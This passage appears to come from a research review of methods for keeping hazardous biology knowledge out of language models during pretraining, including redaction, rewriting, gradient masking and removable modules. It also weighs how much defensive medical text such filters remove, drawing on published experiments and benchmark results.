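Scientific journals faced a similar choice in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could start spreading through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to Nature. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

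Nobody set up such a system in time. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing the full papers after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to share the missing details with only some people. In March, the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It heard that knowing the specific mutations could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and it concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June, so the redacted versions never appeared.

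In 2013, the Journal of Infectious Diseases published redacted papers in which scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. After consulting several federal agencies, they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. The redaction hindered defenders, since other scientists could not use the sequence to check the finding. The sequence was public by the end of 2014, and later work showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

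The botulinum sequence was easy to leave out because it was a single item with clear boundaries. The sensitive details in the flu papers were harder to separate, and some were also useful for surveillance.

Redacting a training corpus is easier than redacting a journal in one respect, because doctors can still read the original document and the developer doesn't have to decide who may see it. But experts spent months on two flu papers, and a developer would need software to handle millions of documents. The software would also have to find every copy. The full flu papers are now public, so cutting the details from one copy would achieve little if the corpus contained others.

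### Machine rewriting

Developers already redact some personal data automatically. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of its pretraining data, but left harm-specific detection for future work. Personal data is relatively easy to find because phone numbers and email addresses follow recognisable patterns. Production content has no such pattern, so a developer would probably need a language model to find and rewrite it.

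Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. The rewrites took 12 forms, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and explained why the subject was sensitive. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the team generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these into moral lessons.

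Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this material. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, followed by harmless extra training on mathematics, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
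| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages gave a worse result than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it.

This is good evidence that rewriting can improve how a model behaves, but little evidence about whether it can remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two work differently. A model needs no special knowledge to produce abuse or agree to a harmful request, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never sees that part is unlikely to learn them. Maini and colleagues wanted their rewrites to preserve the information in the original. Given the same instructions and the toxin review described earlier, their rewriter might keep the facts about production and surround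 them with warnings.

A rewriter can also introduce errors. In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and a child, who describes people "hanging from trees". The caption does not mention trees, and the mob used a light pole. A reader might not notice the error because the detail fits many other lynchings. A rewriter could similarly replace an unusual dose in a medical review with a more typical one. A model trained on the rewrite would then learn something false about a treatment, which could be worse than learning nothing.

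Even a low error rate produces many errors when a developer rewrites many documents. Suppose software rewrites a million reviews, each with 50 facts about treatment, and gets one fact in 1,000 wrong. The corpus would then contain 50,000 false statements. The developer could avoid invented details by only letting the software delete sentences, but this would have the same problems with gaps and boundaries as sentence filters.

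### Rewriting only what comes next

In a newer method from Meta, a rewriter model is trained to copy safe passages unchanged and replace unsafe ones with safe versions (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*). It works on stretches of 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, and receives the preceding text along with each original stretch. A second model compares the original, the rewrite and, later in training, continuations written by the new model itself. The new model is then trained to produce the continuations that the second model ranks highest.

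Tan and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Compared with standard training, its safety score was 18.5% higher in relative terms when they started from an existing model, and 14.4% higher when they trained one from scratch. They had to give the rewriter, also a version of Llama 3.1 8B, extra training because it otherwise refused to rewrite unsafe text. A developer rewriting production content would probably have the same problem, and would then need to secure a model that processes such content without refusing.

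In the toxin review, the 700-word production passage would fill about eight of these stretches. The rewriter could replace them and copy the rest, leaving the sections on diagnosis and treatment unchanged. However, the new model still reads the original text before each continuation. Tan and colleagues include it so that the model learns to steer away from unsafe text, but, as with loss masking, the model may learn from the production passage as context. Their experiments covered generally unsafe web text and did not test whether the model lacked particular technical facts.

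### The cost of rewriting a corpus

Rewriting takes much more computing power than classifying, because a language model has to read each document and then write a new one. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list that flagged 8.42% of the documents in their main corpus. Suppose that they had rewritten all of these documents, and that the documents contained 8.42% of the corpus's tokens. We can roughly estimate the computing power needed with the rule of thumb used earlier for token filters, if we count each token once for reading and once for writing.

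By this estimate, a rewriter with 8 billion parameters would have added about 7% to the compute needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model. A rewriter with 70 billion parameters, which would probably make fewer mistakes, would have added about 57%. Their classifier added less than 1%. The percentage falls as the model being trained gets larger. For a 700-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter rewriter would add only about 0.6%, though checking the rewrites would take additional compute.

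### Deliberately false documents

O'Brien and colleagues tried a different kind of rewriting, making hazardous papers false. They reasoned that if removing knowledge makes a model harder to misuse, teaching it incorrect information might help further. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two versions of the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. In the milder version, non-experts weren't supposed to notice the errors. The other version changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to high-school cell biology. The team then mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

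The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. On multiple-choice tests, they slightly slowed the models' recovery of knowledge during fine-tuning on hazardous papers. On other tests, they were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The false papers still sounded like biology, so they may have made the models better at guessing from the wording of the answers. This is plausible because three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The false papers may also have contradicted one another and failed to teach any consistent false belief, because the team produced each one separately.

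The experiment did not test faithful redaction, which removes the production passage from a review and keeps everything else accurate. Redaction doesn't rely on the model believing anything false, and it avoids the risk that falsification could spread errors into the treatment sections of a mixed document. But the experiment does suggest a problem with measuring redaction's effect. A redacted review would still contain a lot of biological vocabulary, which might raise a model's score on multiple-choice questions even if the model had learned nothing about production.

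Adding errors may work better with tables of numbers than with prose. In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) proposed adding random noise to only the hazardous entries in datasets that pair molecules with measured properties such as toxicity. Scientists could then share the dataset, but a model trained on it would predict badly for dangerous molecules. In their tests, which used simple curves, synthetic data and a chemical property unrelated to weapons, the noise worsened predictions mainly in the chosen region. They also found that omitting the sensitive entries was often enough, although it gave them less control over what a model could work out from the remaining data.

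### How selective gradient masking works

Confining a document's effect on the model avoids the need to edit the document. During training, software calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its predictions on a piece of text, then uses the results, called gradients, to update the weights. Gradient routing controls which weights a piece of text can update, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the model.

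Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking:

1. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word further.
2. When the model reads text labelled as target content, it uses all of its weights, but the software sets the gradients for the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from the text.
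3. When the model reads text labelled as safe, the software switches the reserved weights off. The ordinary weights therefore learn to work without them.
4. When the model reads unlabelled text, it uses all of its weights and can update any of them.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes whatever knowledge they held.

| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights the text can update |
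|---|---|---|
| Target | All | Reserved only |
| Safe | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| None | All | All |

A filter either keeps or removes each document, but selective gradient masking also lets the developer leave a document unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues intend this option for text that the classifier can't label with confidence.

### Where a mixed document would go

If a developer labels the toxin review as target content, all 10,000 words can update only the reserved weights. Deleting those weights later would remove much of what the model learned about symptoms and treatment, as if the developer had deleted the review from the training data. If the developer labels the review as safe, the 700 words on production update the ordinary weights, and the model keeps what it learned about production even after the reserved weights are deleted.

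Leaving the review unlabelled might work better. By the time the model is trained on it, training on other, clearly labelled documents may already have made the reserved weights specialise in production content. The production passage might then mostly update the reserved weights, and the treatment sections might mostly update the ordinary ones. Researchers call this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues found strong absorption in a simple test. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved set of weights, leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models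 grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The team also examined the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, even though nothing restricted its updates to them.

English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than text about production and text about treatment, which share so much vocabulary that both could update the reserved weights. Each story was also in a single language, so the test shows what happens to unlabelled documents but not to mixed ones.

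A developer could make confinement more likely to work by labelling sections instead of whole documents. In the toxin review, the developer could label the production section as target content and the treatment section as safe, and leave only the doubtful paragraphs unlabelled. Misplacing a boundary between sections would do less damage than it does with a filter, because the model would still be trained on the text on both sides.

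### The Wikipedia experiment

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on English Wikipedia. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An existing classifier assigned each article one subject. The team labelled the biology articles as target content, then randomly labelled 10% of the other articles as safe and left the rest unlabelled.

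They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher number means the model is worse at the subject, and a negative number means it is better than the unfiltered model.

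| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter. An unfiltered model would need about 1% of the full training compute to match the masked model's knowledge of biology, and 4% or 5% to match that of the filtered models. Masking caused a small loss of general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because more of their training was on it.

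The middle column matters most for defensive content, because it includes medicine. Masking did much less damage there than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still offers the better trade-off. When they compared the models at points in training where the models were equally good at the neighbouring subjects, the masked model was worse at biology. A developer who cares most about keeping medical knowledge might choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology by this measure.

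The neighbouring articles are also this experiment's closest equivalent to mixed documents. An article on a disease might count as medicine but explain a lot of biology, and most such articles were unlabelled. The results suggest that the model learned some medicine from them while absorbing much of the biology into the reserved weights. But the team measured average loss on whole articles, so the results don't show what happened to individual sentences about treatment.

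Masking was about as hard to reverse as filtering. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model, while the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model that had biology removed after training by a common unlearning method needed only 13 million.

Masking also worked better than filtering when a classifier missed some of the target text. In the bilingual experiment, filtering matched masking only if the classifier found every Spanish story. This matters for mixed documents because classifiers are likely to miss short production passages in long texts. However, masking made the models somewhat worse at English at most levels of classifier accuracy.

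Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and biology made up a larger share of the text than hazardous material would in a real corpus. They also measured only loss, not how well the models answered questions.

### Larger models and removable modules

A related method has worked in models about 20 times as large. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a separate module to each layer for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, it uses the ordinary weights and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the ordinary weights only some of the time (about half in one of the main experiments). The developer can later switch off any combination of modules, so a single training run with four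 restricted subjects gives 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At each size, switching off the modules removed about as much knowledge as filtering. The gap between the restricted models and one trained on all the data widened as the models grew. However, they note in a summary of the work that this gap is relative, and larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

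In another test, half of the training data had no labels. The filter had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so the filtered model learned from any restricted papers in that text. In the model with modules, all parts could learn from unlabelled text. The filtered model was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The model with modules, after the modules for those subjects were removed, was as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

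This is better than filtering, but 60% is still a lot of remaining ability. Some of it probably reflects general language skill. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a classifier is most likely to be unsure about ambiguous documents. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions they want to study next.

Modules might reduce the need to divide mixed documents. A developer could put virology papers into a module, including their vaccine and treatment content, and switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory but off for the public. The laboratory would get all the defensive knowledge without anyone having to separate it from the rest. But a doctor using the public version would lose whatever defensive knowledge the module held. The approach also helps less with open-weight models, because a developer who releases the module gives it to everyone.

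Roland and colleagues tested a simpler design, in which they filtered the restricted papers out of the main training run and then trained a small add-on for each subject. The add-ons performed about as well as the modules when all the labels were correct, but the modules did better when labels were missing or when several subjects were switched on together. Rathi and Radford also suggest that a developer could filter first and teach the model the missing dual-use material later at reasonable cost.

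### Confining a source, or training against it

Another method confines knowledge by source instead of subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models in which each source, such as an article, has its own pattern of neurons within a shared pool. Switching off an article's pattern removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article, and the developer did not need to label the article's subject. A developer who discovered after training that one review contained a dangerous and unusual detail might be able to remove it this way. The method would probably work less well for production content that many reviews repeat, because it is designed to preserve knowledge that sources share.

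Glarou and Jaggi's method, which takes one suppression step on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps, was also fairly selective. It raised their largest model's loss on medical questions by 4.09, about three times as much as filtering alone, but raised its loss on biology questions by only 0.59, about a third more than filtering alone. But using it on mixed documents could do damage. A suppression step on the whole toxin review would push the model to get worse at predicting the treatment sections as well as the production passage.

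### Facts that cannot be confined separately

When one fact serves both purposes, confinement has the same limit as cutting, because switching off the module that holds the fact takes it away from defenders and attackers alike. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a public summary of the work on modules, says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic has not used the modules in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

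## How much defensive text is removed?

Researchers have published how many documents some hazard filters remove, but not how much of the removed text was defensive. O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed figures, reporting the share of documents removed under several settings, but they did not label a sample of those documents by content. From reading examples, they concluded only that false positives were probably common.

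### Documents removed under each setting

O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the main corpus of web pages and the final-stage data, which mixes web pages with academic papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer data. The main corpus has 409,935,485 documents, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the team's unfiltered model. The final-stage data has 89,061,637 documents. The table uses these totals to convert the published shares into numbers of documents.

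| Filter | Main corpus | Final-stage data |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 8.42%, or 34.5 million | 9.36%, or 8.3 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | not stated | 4.96%, or 4.4 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94%, or 3.9 million | 2.02%, or 1.8 million |

These are shares of documents. The keyword list probably removed a larger share of the text, because it flags long documents more often than short ones. If the flagged documents were twice as long as average, the list would have removed about 17% of the tokens in the main corpus.

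The share of text a filter removes also depends on how much text the developer is willing to lose. The keyword list in *Alignment Pretraining*, which targets discussion of AI, flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data in a later stage. These figures are close to those for biology, although the two subjects have little in common. Both teams preferred removing too much to missing target text, so neither set of figures measures how common its subject is.

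Developers usually replace the text a filter removes, so that filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues reused some of the remaining text, and Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents. Neither approach specifically replaces a lost treatment guideline with another. For the final stage of one model, however, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text roughly steady. That model may have lost less defensive text overall than the 4.96% figure suggests.

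### Was 89% of the removed text harmless?

In the main corpus, the keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents, and the classifier checked only those. With a threshold of 0.5, it approved most of them, leaving 0.94% of the corpus flagged. If the classifier was always right, 89% of the documents that the list removed, or about 30.7 million, contained no target content.

The classifier must have made some mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 89%. If its precision on the removed documents is *P* and its recall is *R*, the 11.2% it marked as target content implies a true share of 11.2% × *P*/*R*. The 89% figure is correct only if *P* equals *R*, because false positives and false negatives then cancel out. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%, about 94% of the removed documents would contain no target content. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 40%, about 75% would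 contain none.

The same calculation for the final-stage data, using the same documents and classifier, gives 78% with a threshold of 0.5 and 47% with a threshold of 0.0105. Neither figure is a true error rate, because the choice of threshold depends on which mistakes the developer would rather make.

Llama 3.3 70B also labelled about 11% of a sample of flagged web pages as target content. This agreement only weakly supports the 89% figure, because the classifier was partly trained on those labels and may repeat Llama's mistakes.

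Even a correct figure would not measure how much defensive text the filter removed. Many of the 30.7 million documents are unrelated to medicine. The 3.9 million that the classifier marked as target content may include a lot of defensive text, because the target was the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, which is broader than production content. A filter with this target could delete thousands of papers about vaccines without any of them counting as errors.

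The possible range is wide. The keyword list would have removed 345,000 defensive documents if 1% of the 34.5 million documents were defensive, and more than 10 million if 30% were.

### What the removed documents look like

O'Brien and colleagues print two randomly chosen documents from each source in the final-stage data. All twelve are documents that the filter removed at the lower threshold, 0.0105. The table's last column groups them by what they would help a reader do.

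| Source | Removed text | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Abstract of a review asking whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease | Other medicine |
| Academic papers | Abstract of a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients | Defensive |
| Web pages | Report on a possible way to prevent the rejection of lung transplants | Other medicine |
| Web pages | News story about COVID and oil prices | Irrelevant |
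| Wikipedia | Article on combination antibiotics | Defensive |
| Wikipedia | Article on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID | Irrelevant |
| Stack Exchange | Question about a common error in sequencing RNA from single cells | Other science |
| Stack Exchange | Question about disguising compiled code | Irrelevant |
| FLAN, a set of practice tasks | English-to-French translation exercises | Irrelevant |
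| FLAN | Article on the deadliest viruses, with a summary | Borderline |
| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | Answer on using protein levels to track prostate cancer | Other medicine |
| Camel | Answer on making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria | Defensive |

Three of the twelve are clearly defensive, and none explains how to make or modify a dangerous agent. The article on viruses is borderline because it mentions vaccines and antiviral drugs but is mostly a list of threats.

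These proportions can't be applied to the removed documents as a whole. Each source supplied two examples, although the final-stage data contains 31.1 million academic documents and only 60,000 from Camel. The sample is also very small. Even if the twelve examples were a simple random sample, finding no production content in them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of the removed documents containing some.

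O'Brien and colleagues also read several documents from each source. The removed papers were often about biomedicine, public health or virology. To them, most of the removed Stack Exchange pages looked like mistakes. On Wikipedia, the likely mistakes were non-technical articles about pandemics, while the likely correct removals included articles about drugs and antimicrobial resistance.

By that standard, the filter was probably right to remove the article on combination antibiotics, which explains why doctors combine drugs to treat resistant infections. A count of false positives would therefore exclude the article, but a count of lost defensive text should include it. The basketball article belongs only in the count of false positives, because it was clearly removed by mistake but has no defensive value.

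Defensive and irrelevant documents need separate counts because irrelevant ones are much easier to replace. If a filter removes a story about oil prices because it mentions a virus, a large web corpus still contains many other stories about oil prices, most of which don't mention one. Papers on treating a particular infection are scarcer and share much of their vocabulary, so a filter that removes one is likely to remove others.

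### Academic papers lose the most

The keyword list removed a larger share of academic papers than of the data overall, and academic papers contain much of the detailed defensive text. O'Brien and colleagues report that the vast majority of documents removed from the final-stage data were papers or web pages. They show the split only in a chart, but the published totals allow a rough estimate.

The final-stage data included 20.5 million web pages. If the keyword list flagged 8.42% of them, as it did in the main corpus, it removed about 1.7 million. The list removed 8.3 million documents in total, so most of the other 6.6 million must have been papers. It therefore removed roughly a fifth of the 31.1 million academic documents. The same method suggests that the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed at most about 5% of the academic documents.

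The final-stage web pages may not have matched the main corpus, so the true figures could be somewhat different. But a developer who reported only that the keyword list removed 9.36% of documents would tell readers little about its effect on medical research.

### Precedents from toxicity filters

Researchers have measured similar side effects in filters for toxic language. Dodge and colleagues examined the pages excluded from the C4 corpus and found that its blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

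Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on English web pages collected in August 2024. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each, used software to find people's names, and matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. "Post-colonial" people in their study include some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database, and the table shows the share of these mentions that five of the filters removed.

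| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

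Four of the five filters removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men from the same group. The pattern by origin was less consistent. The Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial people more often than mentions of Western people of the same gender, but the C4 list did the opposite.

A low overall removal rate can therefore hide differences between groups or topics. The profanity-check classifier removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but it removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. A hazard filter could likewise remove a small share of a corpus but a large share of its text about treating a rare infection.

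However, a higher removal rate is not necessarily a mistake. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked the occupations of the people whose mentions the filters removed. For Western women, the most common was "pornographic actor", which was not among their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Part of the gap therefore came from removing sexual content, which these filters often target. Similarly, someone would have to read the removed vaccine papers to find out whether a hazard filter removes too many.

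The filters also differed in which text they flagged. The profanity-check and fastText classifiers flagged similar numbers of sentences, 2,155 and 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that fastText did. Measuring the loss from one hazard filter might therefore reveal little about the loss from another, even if both remove the same share of the corpus.

Ordinary scientific vocabulary can also trigger a toxicity filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which covers text that people plant to disrupt AI training, reports that C4's word list rejected about half the pages in a test collection about sexual selection, a standard subject in evolutionary biology.

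A developer could adapt Stranisci and Hardmeier's method to count the names of drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests before and after filtering. Software could easily do this for a whole corpus. The counts would show which treatments the filter affects most, but they would not measure defensive text directly, because a drug's name can appear in a share-price report as well as in medical advice.

### What developers disclose

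Developers of general-purpose models have disclosed little about their hazard filters. In an August 2025 review of documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account of this filtering. The review does not cover system cards published since then.

Anthropic's published experiment is more detailed. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers, give the threshold they chose and report the effects on the model, but they do not give the share of documents removed at that threshold or an error rate on the real corpus. Their method could therefore have removed a lot of defensive text or very little.

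Developers also disclose less than they used to about how they filter toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. They found no mention of a filtering method for ten of the models they classified, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies keep their training methods private for competitive reasons and because they risk copyright lawsuits. These are plausible reasons not to release the data or describe it in detail, but weaker reasons to withhold the percentage of documents that a hazard filter removed, since that figure would reveal little about any particular source.

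As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the documents their filters removed. But the web corpus they started from is public, and they released their filtering code. Another team with the same term list and classifier could in principle reproduce the removals and label a sample.

Some developers of biological models have been more specific about what they excluded. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* summarises which viral data the teams behind Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out. These exclusions are easier to describe because each viral genome is labelled with the virus it comes from, while the paragraphs of a medical review aren't labelled by purpose.

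Open developers publish removal figures for ordinary data cleaning. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the number of web documents removed at each step as the total fell from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion. A developer could add a line for a hazard filter to such a table, but it wouldn't show how much of the removed text was defensive.

### Existing ways to check a filter

*CuraWeb* (2026) checked whether the cleaning rules for its web corpus removed useful text. It estimated each rule's precision from samples labelled with a model's help and checked by hand, and dropped five rules, including a length limit that would have deleted long technical specifications. The remaining rules removed about 4.9 billion documents with an overall precision of 90%, so by that estimate roughly half a billion of those documents should have been kept.

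The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the model's developers scored random samples of thousands of web pages from each subject area and measured how many tokens each possible filter would remove. They found that standard cleaning rules would delete 80–88% of the tokens in web pages about science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. An average across all web pages could have hidden that loss.

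A developer could use token labels like those that Rathi and Radford used to measure what a hazard filter removes from mixed documents. If half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, deleting those documents would remove one non-medical token for every medical one. The developer could calculate the same ratio for defensive and production content, but the labels would have to mark each token's purpose instead of its subject.

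### How to measure the loss of defensive text

A developer could combine these methods in four steps:

1. Sort the removed documents by genre, such as reviews, textbooks, patents, threat reports, treatment guidelines and news, and draw a random sample from each.
2. Have at least two specialists label every passage as defensive, production, both or neither, without knowing the classifier's score.
3. Add up the tokens under each label, weighting each genre by its share of the removed documents.
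4. Report the number of defensive tokens lost for each production token removed, with a margin of error.

Passages that serve both defensive and production purposes should be counted separately. If the specialists had to assign each one to a single category, the result would depend on choices that have no correct answer.

The developer should also label a sample of the documents the filter kept, to estimate how much defensive text remains. Suppose a filter removes 8 billion tokens of defensive text. If 16 billion remain, the filter has removed a third of the defensive text, but if 152 billion remain, it has removed only 5%.

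### A worked example

Suppose a developer draws a simple random sample of 400 documents, containing 600,000 tokens in total, from the 34.5 million that the keyword list removed. The specialists find 90,000 tokens of defensive passages across 120 documents and 3,000 tokens of production passages across 8, so the filter removed 30 defensive tokens for each production token. These results are invented.

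In a random sample of 400 removed documents, 30% contain defensive passages. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* documents is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 4.5 percentage points. The true share is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%, or 8.8 to 11.9 million documents. The margin hardly depends on how many documents the filter removed, so a sample of 400 would be about as precise for a corpus ten times as large.

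The estimate for production content is much less certain because it rests on only 8 documents, or 2% of the sample. A 95% interval suited to rare events runs from about 1% to 3.9%. This uncertainty alone means the ratio of 30 to 1 could be anywhere from about 15 to 1 to about 60 to 1. Differences in passage length would widen the range further.

The developer could improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from documents with high classifier scores, where production content is probably more common, and adjusting the totals to correct for the oversampling. If 16% of the high-scoring documents contained production passages, a sample of 400 would include about 64 such documents instead of 8. The developer would still need to sample low-scoring documents, because a small share of a very large group can add up to a lot of text.

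Reporting results for each genre would also require a larger sample. If the developer divided 400 documents equally among eight genres, each would have 50, and the margin of error for each could be as large as 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points for every genre would take about 3,200 documents in total.

These margins account for sampling error but not labelling mistakes, which matter most when the content is rare. Suppose the specialists miss 10% of the documents with production content and wrongly find it in 1% of the others. If they report it in 2% of the sample, the true share is only about 1.1%, and nearly half of the apparent cases are mistakes. A second, independent check of every document labelled as having production content would correct many of these mistakes.

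Labelling a sample of 400 documents is manageable, though labelling a whole corpus would be impractical. At 1,500 tokens each, the 400 documents would contain about 450,000 words, which takes about 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if careful labelling took three times as long, two specialists could finish in about two and a half weeks. By comparison, the computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' training runs cost $476,000.

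## Does a filtered model become worse at treatment and detection?

Filtering has barely lowered models' scores on broad knowledge tests, but those tests contain few questions about treating or detecting the agents the filters target. Literature searches found no 2026 study that removed hazardous biology from a model's training data and then tested it on diagnosis, treatment or outbreak response. The searches did not cover cyber defence, news or company reports, so such studies may exist. For now, the evidence comes from broad knowledge tests, models trained on data with all medical content filtered out, and protein models.

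### Why losing text need not mean losing knowledge

A model can still learn about a treatment when a filter removes many of the documents that describe it. Suppose a filter removes one document in five at random. A fact that appears in only one document has a 20% chance of being lost. If it appears in ten, the chance that the filter removes all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

If a filter removes 90% of the documents about a rare toxin at random, a fact found in ten of them has a 35% chance of disappearing completely, and on average one copy survives. A fact found in 1,000 of them would still have about 100 copies. Real filters, however, tend to remove papers about the same toxin together.

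The loss should therefore be greatest for specialised facts about rare agents. For a toxin that causes paralysis, for example, advice on keeping the patient breathing appears throughout the intensive care literature, most of which never mentions the toxin, but the latest time at which its antidote still works may appear only in papers about the toxin. Models also tend to learn a fact better the more often it appears in the training data, so reducing the number of copies from ten to one may do more damage than reducing it from 1,000 to 100.

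### Scores on broad tests hardly change

O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with four filtered ones. The table gives their scores on two versions of WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The first version of WMDP-Bio leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The second gives the model one choice at a time. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and both versions of WMDP-Bio.

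| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keyword list | List, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
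| List, then classifier | Keyword list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four filters removed a large part of the targeted knowledge, and none lowered the MMLU score by more than 1.8 points. Some of the differences are probably noise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone could move a score by about 0.8 points either way. The paper also reports a second set of scores for what appear to be the same models. The unfiltered model leads the best filtered one on MMLU by almost a point in the second set, compared with a tenth of a point in the first.

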